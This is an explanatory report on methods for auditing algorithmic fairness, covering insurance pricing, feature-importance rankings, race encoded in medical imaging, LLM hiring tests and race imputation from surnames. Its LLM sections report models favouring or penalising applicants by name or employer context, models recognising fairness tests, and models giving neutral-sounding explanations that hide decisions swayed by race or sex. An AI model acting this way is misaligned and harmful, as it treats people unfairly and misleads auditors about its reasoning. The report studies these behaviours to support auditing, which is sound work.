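Suppose the tolerance is $20 and the estimated gap is $5. If the interval runs from $2 to $8, the insurer passes, even though the gap would be significant in an ordinary test. If the interval runs from −$30 to $40, the gap would not be significant in an ordinary test, but the insurer would not pass under the new rule. This gives companies a reason to supply more data.

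The verdict depends heavily on the tolerance, so the auditor should set it before seeing the results. Huang and Hooker required each insurer to meet two limits. The gap between the two groups' prices could be at most 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and the ratio of those prices had to be at least 0.8, which allows one group to pay up to 25% more. All 34 insurers failed the 5% limit, since even the lowest interval started at nearly 8%. Under the ratio limit alone, 17 insurers would have passed, 9 would have failed, and the results for the other 8 would have been inconclusive.

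### What feature-importance scores can miss

Auditors also use feature-importance scores to look for proxies, most often with a method called SHAP. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for a person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the features. A feature's share is how much adding it changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Auditors then rank the features by the average size of their shares over many people.

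A high score shows that a feature is influential, but not that it is associated with race or sex, so the auditor has to measure association separately. An auditor who ranks features individually can also miss a proxy that is spread across many of them, such as the 58-feature proxy in the crime model.

Rankings of feature importance are also unreliable when features are strongly correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model in which postcode and income are correlated and predict repayment about equally well. An auditor might find that postcode is the third most important feature and suspect that it is a proxy for race. But if the lender retrained the model on the same data with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training), income might come third and postcode eighth.

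This can happen with gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier trees. If the first tree uses postcode, it captures much of the information that postcode and income share, so income adds less in later trees.

Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of such features can have three desirable properties at once: matching what each model does, staying the same after retraining, and ordering every pair of features. If one model relies more on postcode and another more on income, no single ranking can match both. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

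For proxy audits, they derived a more specific result. An audit that ranks a suspected proxy against another feature is equivalent to a coin flip under these conditions:

- The two features are strongly correlated.
- Their average importance over many training runs is so similar that the difference is lost in the variation between runs.
- Training involves randomness and doesn't favour either feature.
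- The auditor examines only one model.

Two auditors examining separately trained models would then disagree half the time. In a simulation, Caraker and colleagues varied the correlation between two features and the difference between their true effects on the outcome. The table shows how often two models ranked the features in opposite orders.

| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1.0 |
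|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |

When the effects are equal, the ranking is random even at a correlation of 0.5. At higher correlations, the ranking can also be unstable for features whose effects differ. It isn't clear exactly how much the effects must differ for the ranking to be stable, because in another simulation by the same researchers, with a correlation of 0.9, the reversals disappeared once the effects differed by 0.2. In real data, Caraker and colleagues found some instability in the rankings for 68% of 77 public datasets.

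The result is about which feature ranks higher, not whether a feature matters at all. At a correlation of 0.9, the gradient-boosted models used the favoured feature between 1.3 and 2.5 times as often as the others in its group, depending on the depth of the trees. Audits should therefore be more consistent on whether postcode has any appreciable influence than on whether it outranks income. SHAP also correctly describes each individual model, so a second audit of the same lender's model won't reverse the finding, but retraining the model might.

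Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different random seeds and averaging their SHAP scores. They report that this reduces reversals to below 1% and shows features as tied when the data can't separate them. But the average describes what the training process tends to produce, and the model a lender uses may rely on postcode more than most of the others do, so the auditor should examine that model as well. Outside auditors may be unable to do the averaging, since they would need the training data and the means to retrain the model.

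## Proxies in images, text and language models

A lender that suspects its model of using postcode as a proxy can delete that column and retrain the model. A hospital can't do the same with a chest X-ray, because any information about race lies in patterns across many pixels. A 320 by 320 pixel image is a list of 102,400 numbers, none of which reveals anything about the patient on its own. Free text, such as a job application, presents a similar problem. Pronouns, earlier jobs, hobbies and phrasing can all reveal an applicant's sex, and deleting any one of these leaves the others.

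### Recovering race from X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the probability that a network rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

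The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers then looked for a simple explanation, such as differences in body size or illness.

| Information used to identify Black patients | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray with no sign of disease | 0.95 |
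| Chest X-ray with bone density information removed | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these explanations comes close to accounting for the accuracy on X-rays. Differences in equipment don't either, because the networks still did well when all the images came from one type of machine or one hospital site. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Illness may therefore contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest, although equalising the data may also have left the network with fewer images to learn from.

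Gichoya and colleagues could not find the information about race in any particular part of the image. In most cases, a network that saw only one-ninth of an X-ray did almost as well as one that saw the whole image. Another network could still identify race after a filter had removed so much that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the image was an X-ray. Heavy blurring reduced the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but it would presumably hide signs of disease too.

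Race is harder to predict from some other scans. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but their predictions of race were less accurate and were unreliable at another institution. To predict race, the networks seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

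### What a probe can show

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race, but a hospital wants one that recognises disease. To test whether a diagnostic network also picks up race, researchers use a probe. They freeze the trained network, remove its last layer, and train a new, simple layer to predict race from the list of numbers, or representation, that the network produces for each image. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) did this with a network that detected disease in chest X-rays in *Reading Race*, an early version of Gichoya and colleagues' study. The probe recovered race with an AUC of 0.86.

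A successful probe shows that a model could use a proxy, but not that it does. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers. The first tracks fluid around the lungs, and the second differs between Black and white patients. If the network's disease score is three times the first number and doesn't depend on the second, a probe can still read race from the second number, but changing that number would not alter any diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish whether a model actually uses such information.

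Researchers can train many versions of a model and check whether those that encode a characteristic more strongly also have wider gaps in their errors. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* calls this shortcut testing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, made a similar comparison using models trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital. Models that encoded age more strongly had a wider gap between young and old patients in how often they declared ill patients healthy (a correlation of 0.82). For race, the correlation was 0.71 when the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. These results suggest that the encoding contributes to the gaps, but another difference between the versions, such as training time, could both strengthen the encoding and widen the gap.

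In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the use of patient characteristics more directly, on 230,697 X-rays from the same hospital. They took representations from six general-purpose image models and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a given characteristic. They then retrained a simple classifier on what was left and measured how much worse it became at detecting ten findings, such as pneumonia.

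| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | AUC lost in diagnosis after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The probe recovered race more easily than heart failure, but removing heart failure reduced accuracy 12 times as much as removing race did. Diagnostic accuracy still differed between racial groups, by 0.069 on average. The gap tracked differences between groups in how common each finding was, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow it. Such gaps can matter to patients whatever their cause. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that another general-purpose model underdiagnosed Black and female patients and had larger gaps between groups than board-certified radiologists did.

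Kim and colleagues' test removes only linear information, and a more flexible probe could still recover race from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91. They also retrained the classifier, so the test measures whether diagnosis requires information about race. A classifier that had been using race may have switched to other information. Four of the six image models had learned from ordinary images, not medical ones. Yang and colleagues trained theirs to diagnose disease, which gave those models more opportunity to learn to use race as a shortcut. The studies agree better on age, which was among the five characteristics whose removal reduced accuracy the most.

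### Corrections that fail at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. Some of their methods gave more weight to certain groups during training. Others trained the network to make it harder for an opposing model to predict the patient's group from its representation. At the original hospital, ordinary models had missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best corrected models closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy, though in some tasks fairer models had less reliable risk scores for some groups.

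The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not consistently fairer elsewhere. For 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and characteristic, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. For three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. The models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, so a probe may help a developer choose between versions even though it can't prove that a model uses the information. The evidence on race is limited because only two of the six X-ray datasets record it. A hospital that buys a corrected model still has to measure the gaps among its own patients.

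### Tests that change only a name or a dialect

Employers often remove names from applications before anyone reads them. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas, then asked GPT-3.5 to rate the applications. The impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. An earlier job or a dialect can be enough to reveal race or sex.

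Auditors use paired tests to find out whether a language model reacts to such clues. They submit two versions of the same application that differ only in a clue to group membership, usually the name, and compare the model's answers. Researchers have long tested human employers in the same way. Gaebler and colleagues ran paired tests on eight models that are now old, and most of the models gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white applicants.

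A dialect test changes the grammar of a text but keeps its meaning. "She be working late" in African American English means roughly the same as "she usually works late". Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. The models' responses were more favorable when a prompt stated someone's race than when only the dialect revealed it, so training a model to give polite responses about race may hide a prejudice without removing it. The tests of newer models described below don't vary dialect, so they can't show whether this prejudice persists.

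### Name tests on newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,006 real American job adverts and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The researchers then asked 14 language models whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer don't affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap is

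(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points a field experiment found among large American employers. Later models gave very different results.

| Model | White callback rate minus Black (points) | Significant at 1% |
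|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | No |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' efforts to align their models caused it, but their panel includes only one model from 2023.

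The average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

The newest models show even less difference between groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) gave identical job applications, credit files and emergency cases under different names to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. The models rated the cases, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked cases four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. Cases with Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale, which may be a small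 real preference or chance. The result is firmer for hiring than for rankings of loan applicants and emergency patients, where the study could have missed a modest penalty.

Young and Matthews (2026) found a similar result in medicine in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. They tested 17 models on cases of patients in pain and found no difference by race or sex that remained significant after correction for all the comparisons. Pain ratings were nearly identical across groups, but estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and the first of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 points. The choice of model mattered far more than race or sex. The same white male patients received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

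Salary estimates are an exception. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them older, all estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8% on average. However, the versions differed in adjectives as well as names, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with the same adjectives for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it told the model to act as a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent. A model can therefore pass a test on interviews and still suggest lower pay for women.

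### What paired tests miss

Gaebler and colleagues point out that a hiring system that deletes names before scoring would pass their name test, because the model would receive two identical applications. The system could still infer race from the rest of the application and act on it. A paired test also compares equally qualified applicants by design, so it can't show how a system's decisions will affect a real pool of applicants whose qualifications differ. The employer still needs the impact ratio to measure that effect.

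Names carry information about class, education and nationality as well as race. If the Black names in a test suggest poorer families than the white names, a model that penalises poverty will seem to penalise race. Using many names per group prevents a single odd name from deciding the result, but doesn't separate race from class. Other clues have similar problems. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different clues to the same group changed models' answers differently, sometimes in opposite directions.

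Changing only the name can also produce an implausible person, such as a man who once captained a women's rugby team. Gaebler and colleagues tried to remove details that might contradict the new identity, including references to a husband or wife. Keita and colleagues instead added matching affiliations and languages. This makes the applicants more believable but leaves it unclear which detail caused any difference.

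Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models tied them every time. When asked afterwards what the task was for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about how they treat race. Vohra and Ravikiran had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality. Even then, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any demographic difference they measured.

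A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Young and Matthews cite an earlier test in which six models changed their decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of exact repetitions. An auditor who finds that 10% of decisions change when the name changes needs to know how many would have changed with the same name.

### Realistic hiring prompts

Many paired tests use short prompts with little detail about the employer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this can make a model look fairer than it is. With simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. When they kept those instructions but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gaps rose to as much as 12 points.

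The added detail always shifted decisions in favour of Black and female applicants. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap persisted when the researchers deleted the page's praise for diversity, which had seemed a likely cause. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore find no gap when testing a prompt, then create one later by adding a sentence.

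The models' stated reasoning did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for references to race or sex, also had GPT-4o review it, and found none. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and there too the model gave only neutral-sounding reasons. A human reviewer who reads one explanation at a time would have no reason to object, and the gap appears only when someone compares the decisions.

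In another test, the researchers left out names and added membership of a college alumni network. Some applicants were listed as alumni network members at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The open models they tested favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. College also signals prestige and region, so this test alone can't prove that the models were responding to race.

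### Editing a model's internal representations

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models themselves. They gave each model short invented cases that differed in race or sex and recorded its internal representations. The difference between the two groups' average representations gives a direction, u, along which the model encodes race, for example. The researchers then adjusted every representation v as the model read an application:

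v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the race direction, with length 1, v·u is the representation's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If positions average 2 for white applicants and 6 for Black applicants, b is 4, and the edit moves every applicant to 4. The edit doesn't change anything the model encodes at right angles to u.

The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. Written instructions had left gaps of up to 11 points in the same models. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using invented cases unrelated to these résumés. This makes it more likely that the models had been inferring race from the college. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 points for the fourth.

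An employer can make this edit only if it has access to the model's internal workings, which rules out services such as GPT-4o. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and male with female candidates, using résumés from information technology. The edit also removes only one direction per characteristic, and Kim and colleagues' work on X-rays shows that a model can retain plenty of information about race after the linear part is removed.

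### Everyday decisions by AI agents

An AI agent acting on a person's behalf, for example by booking appointments or shopping, may make dozens of small choices that nobody would think to audit. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) looked for gaps in such choices between demographic groups, which differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. It based its scenarios on activities such as giving medicine to a child with a fever, taken from an American survey of how people spend their time. GPT-5.4 played 20 characters from each group and chose between two reasonable actions for each character.

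The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Some patterns recurred in unrelated situations. In 20 scenarios about how to contact a service, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose a formal channel, such as an online form, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. An agent that applied this pattern to a real user might phone a clinic instead of booking online, leaving the user without a record to support a later complaint. In almost half of the scenarios, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, which is a stronger stereotype than a difference in averages.

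The figure of 506 does not measure how common bias is, because Alexander and colleagues were searching for gaps and could replace a scenario that showed none up to three times. With four attempts at a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce up to about 150 gaps among the 804 combinations of activity and characteristic they tested. Most of the gaps are probably real features of the model, though, because more than 90% of those they retested had the same pattern in Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The researchers also told the model which group each character belonged to, so the results show which stereotypes an agent might apply, but not how often an agent would infer a real user's race and act on it.

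In the crowd audit, 500 American adults compared pairs of cases and chose which more urgently needed review. They gave priority to scenarios with higher stakes and to those in which a whole group acted alike. The size of the gap affected their choices only for political ideology. Participants agreed with one another on 52.9% of repeated comparisons, barely more than chance. Some dismissed gaps that matched their own stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, while another thought it was what a woman would do.

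## Auditing when group membership is not recorded

Researchers testing a language model can invent applicants and choose their race or sex, but a lender calculating an impact ratio for its real applicants needs to know each one's group and often has no record of it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main American law against discrimination in lending, generally bars lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex, with mortgages the main exception. A car lender, for example, must avoid racial discrimination without asking applicants their race. Health plans also lack this information for most of their members. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, attribute this to the cost of collecting it and to people's fear that an answer will count against them.

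### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American auditors usually fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that someone belongs to each racial or ethnic group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, adopted it for car loans and other non-mortgage credit. The procedure in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) is roughly as follows:

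1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 surnames. The list gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each of six groups. For example, 73% of people called Smith are white.
2. Find the applicant's address on a map and identify the small census area around it, or the postcode area if the address is imprecise.
3. For each group, calculate the share of all its adult members in the country who live in that area.
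4. Multiply the surname figure by the area figure for each group, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

In symbols,

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the applicant's area holds 0.010% of all Black residents and 0.002% of all white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.40 × 0.010% = 0.0040% for Black and 0.60 × 0.002% = 0.0012% for white. The probability that the applicant is Black is the first product divided by the sum of both, 0.0040/0.0052, or about 77%.

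If the country has five times as many white residents as Black ones, this area is half Black and half white. Living there still raises the probability that a person is Black from 40% to 77%, because a half-Black area is unusual in such a country.

Adding a first name means also multiplying by the share of each group that has that name. If the name is three times as common among Black people as among white people, the probability that the applicant is Black rises to 91%, and if it is three times as common among white people, the probability falls to 53%. According to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), first names are especially useful for identifying Black people, who often share surnames with white people but have more distinctive first names.

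Multiplying the figures is valid only if surname, first name and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other break this assumption. The census surname list leaves out about 10% of the population, and the CFPB excluded applicants whose surnames were not on it. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) proposes a model that learns from the listed names to estimate the racial make-up of unlisted ones. Few places outside the United States have such a list, so *ℓBISG* (2026) offers a version that needs only lists of names associated with each group.

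The CFPB used BISG estimates of race in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement in 2013. Critics argued that the method exaggerated the harm. Meta has used estimated race to check who sees certain advertisements.

### Who the estimates get wrong

Six southern states record voters' self-reported race, so researchers can check the estimates against it. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) did this for more than 38 million voters, using estimates based on first names as well as surnames and addresses. The table shows how often the group estimated as most likely matched the voter's self-reported race.

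| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Part of the difference between women and men comes from women changing their surnames when they marry. The method tends to classify an Asian woman as white if she takes a white husband's surname. Old North Carolina voter files show women's previous surnames. Among Asian women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, the method was right for 13.5% using the new surname and 40.1% using the old one. For Hispanic women, the figures were 10.9% and 50.6%. But excluding all women who share a surname with a partner of another race only halves the gap between Asian women and men.

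These errors bias an audit if the women with such surnames also have different outcomes. Let m be their share of all women in the group, and let δ be the average outcome of the other women minus theirs. If the method gives these women an average probability a₁ of belonging to their own group, and gives the other women a₀, then Dasanaike shows that the error in the group's estimated outcome is

m(1 − m)(a₀ − a₁)δ / (m·a₁ + (1 − m)·a₀)

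Suppose that 13% of a lender's Asian female applicants have surnames that lead an audit to assign them a 0.15 probability of being Asian, while the rest are assigned 0.65. Suppose also that the lender approves the first group 10 percentage points more often than the second. An audit that weights applicants by these probabilities would understate Asian women's approval rate by about 1 point. That error is small relative to a 20-point gap in approval rates between Asian women and another group, but it is about half of a 2-point gap.

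### Labels and probabilities

An auditor has to decide how to count an applicant who is 77% likely to be Black. The auditor can label the applicant Black, or more strictly, label only people above a cut-off, such as 80%, and drop everyone else. The auditor can also keep the probability and count the applicant as 0.77 of a Black person and 0.23 of a white person.

Labelling each person with their most likely race undercounts minorities even when the probabilities are right. If ten people are each 40% likely to be Black and 60% likely to be white, about four are Black, but the labels count none. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found that labels in a commercial voter file undercounted Black voters in North Carolina by 28.2%. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points and labelling for the other 11.9.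 The researchers advise keeping the probabilities where possible. If a task requires labels, an auditor can assign them jointly so that each group's total matches the one implied by the probabilities.

Labels can also distort the measured gap between groups. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, imagine a rich area with 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and a poor area with 30 of A and 70 of B. An auditor who knows only where people live labels everyone in the rich area A and everyone in the poor area B. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to different approval rates.

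| Approved in rich area (A, B) | Approved in poor area (A, B) | True gap (points) | Gap from labels | Gap from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| 70%, 90% | 20%, 40% | 0 | 42 | 17 |

Labels exaggerate the gap in every row, and in the last row they show a gap where none exists. Probabilities give the correct gap only when the lender treats neighbours alike. In the third row, the lender favours A over B within each area, so probabilities understate the gap. This is a serious weakness because a discrimination audit most needs to find unequal treatment of neighbours.

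Chen and colleagues found both errors in about 17 million real mortgage applications, which include self-reported race. They imputed race from location alone because the public data leave out surnames. Labels overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while probabilities understated them. A higher cut-off made the overstatement worse and forced the auditor to drop more applicants, 63% at a 90% cut-off compared with 6.5% at a 50% cut-off.

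Labels can also make a wrong answer look precise. In a simulation in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026), using the most likely label made the confidence interval 39% narrower for the comparison that the data measured least well. That interval contained the true value only 1% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

Kurbucz also compared the methods on 464,700 voters in one North Carolina county, using the number of general elections each person had voted in as the outcome. The table shows the gap relative to white voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations.

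| Group | Self-reported race | Probabilities | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |

Probabilities gave estimates close to the two large gaps, while labels understated them by about a fifth. For the small Black gap, labels came closer, though neither method did well. Conditions were also favourable, because Kurbucz imputed race only from surnames, which had almost no connection with turnout once race and precinct were known. When he imputed race in the Adult census data from features such as occupation, which affect income directly, one combined measure of the racial gaps was −0.584, compared with −0.079 using recorded race. A lender's audit has a similar problem if it estimates race partly from address and address also affects who gets a loan.

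McCartan and Fisher developed a correction, BIRDiE, that uses surnames to remove some of this bias. In North Carolina, it reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place, but this can be false when people take a spouse's surname. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated difference in party support between Asian women and men.

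### Bounds on the true gap

Without further assumptions, an auditor cannot calculate the exact gap. In the second row of the table of invented lenders, the auditor knows that 73 of 100 people in the rich area got loans and 27 of 100 in the poor area. If as many of those loans as possible went to members of A, A would have 97 approvals and B would have 3. If as many as possible went to members of B, A would have 43 and B would have 57. The true gap could be anywhere from 94 points in A's favour to 14 points in B's. The first row is an exception, because everyone in one area got a loan and nobody in the other did, so the gap must be 40 points.

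Kallus and colleagues worked out how to calculate the narrowest possible range for several measures of disparity. They tried this on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to estimate race. The ranges were wide and all included zero, so the data could not show whether any group was at a disadvantage. Using surnames as well would probably have narrowed the ranges.

The results were more useful for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Certain genes are closely related to both race and the right dose, so they greatly narrow the range of possible disparities. Among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was clearly less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. The results did not show whether it favoured white or Black patients.

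Reporting a range from −14 to 94 does not help a regulator much, but it is more honest than reporting a single figure of 46. The width of the range also shows how much an auditor could gain from better data.

### Imputed race in an insurance audit

Insurance auditors may also use imputed race in a regression that predicts prices, as Colorado's draft testing rules contemplate. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this approach on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. They then compared voters' self-reported race with the group most likely given their names and postcode.

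Only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters were labelled Black, while 32% were labelled white. Of the people labelled Black, 22% were white. Based on self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'.

Labels that mix the groups should shrink this gap. Suppose everyone paid exactly the average for their true group. People labelled Black would then pay only $2.08 more than the white average, because many of them are white. People labelled white would pay $0.37 more than that average, because some of them are not white. The gap between the labels would be $1.71.

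With actual premiums, however, the gap between the labels was $3.42, which is 29% too large, because the labelling errors depended on postcode. A white person in a mostly Black postcode is more likely to be labelled "Black" and also pays that postcode's premium, and the same happens in reverse to a Black person in a mostly white postcode. The labels therefore partly measure the kind of area people live in.

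The same labels reduced the Asian gap from $2.04 to $1.77, so an insurer can't correct its results with one standard adjustment. After controlling for age, sex and neighbourhood conditions such as poverty, the Black gap was still $2.27 with the labels, compared with $1.74 with self-reported race.

These premiums varied only by postcode, age and sex, so errors related to address are unusually important. Real premiums also depend on driving records and credit, so the distortion could be smaller or in the opposite direction.

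### Collecting real demographic data

A lender that imputes race still holds sensitive data, in the form of guesses that people never agreed to and that are often wrong. The privacy risks of collecting real data should be weighed against these problems.

The simplest alternative is to ask people which groups they belong to. The CFPB's rules require mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, but applicants need not answer. If they decline, the lender records these details as far as possible from their appearance or surname. For other loans, the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) kept the general ban on collecting such data but allowed lenders to collect it to test themselves for discrimination.

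People may reasonably fear that a lender will use their answers about race against them. The lender can store the answers where the people and models that make decisions can't reach them, but applicants have to take its word for this. Applicants who don't trust the lender may leave the question blank, which biases the results. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 Black applicants and 600 of 1,000 white ones, then sends a survey. If 40% of white applicants and 40% of approved Black applicants reply, but only 20% of rejected Black applicants do, the survey will show approval rates of 67% for Black applicants and 60% for white ones. Asking before the decision keeps the outcome from affecting who replies. Even a partial survey is useful for checking imputed race against applicants' own answers.

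A trusted third party could hold the answers instead. The insurer would send it a list of decisions, and the third party would match them to people's race and return only the results for each group. Xin and colleagues, drawing on work for the British government, consider this more reliable than imputation in many cases, though they didn't test it. But one organisation would hold sensitive data on the customers of many companies, which could attract hackers and governments that want to use the data for other purposes. It could limit the damage by storing little besides an identifier and a group for each person, and by deleting each company's decisions after the audit. Customers would still need a reason to trust the third party more than their insurer.

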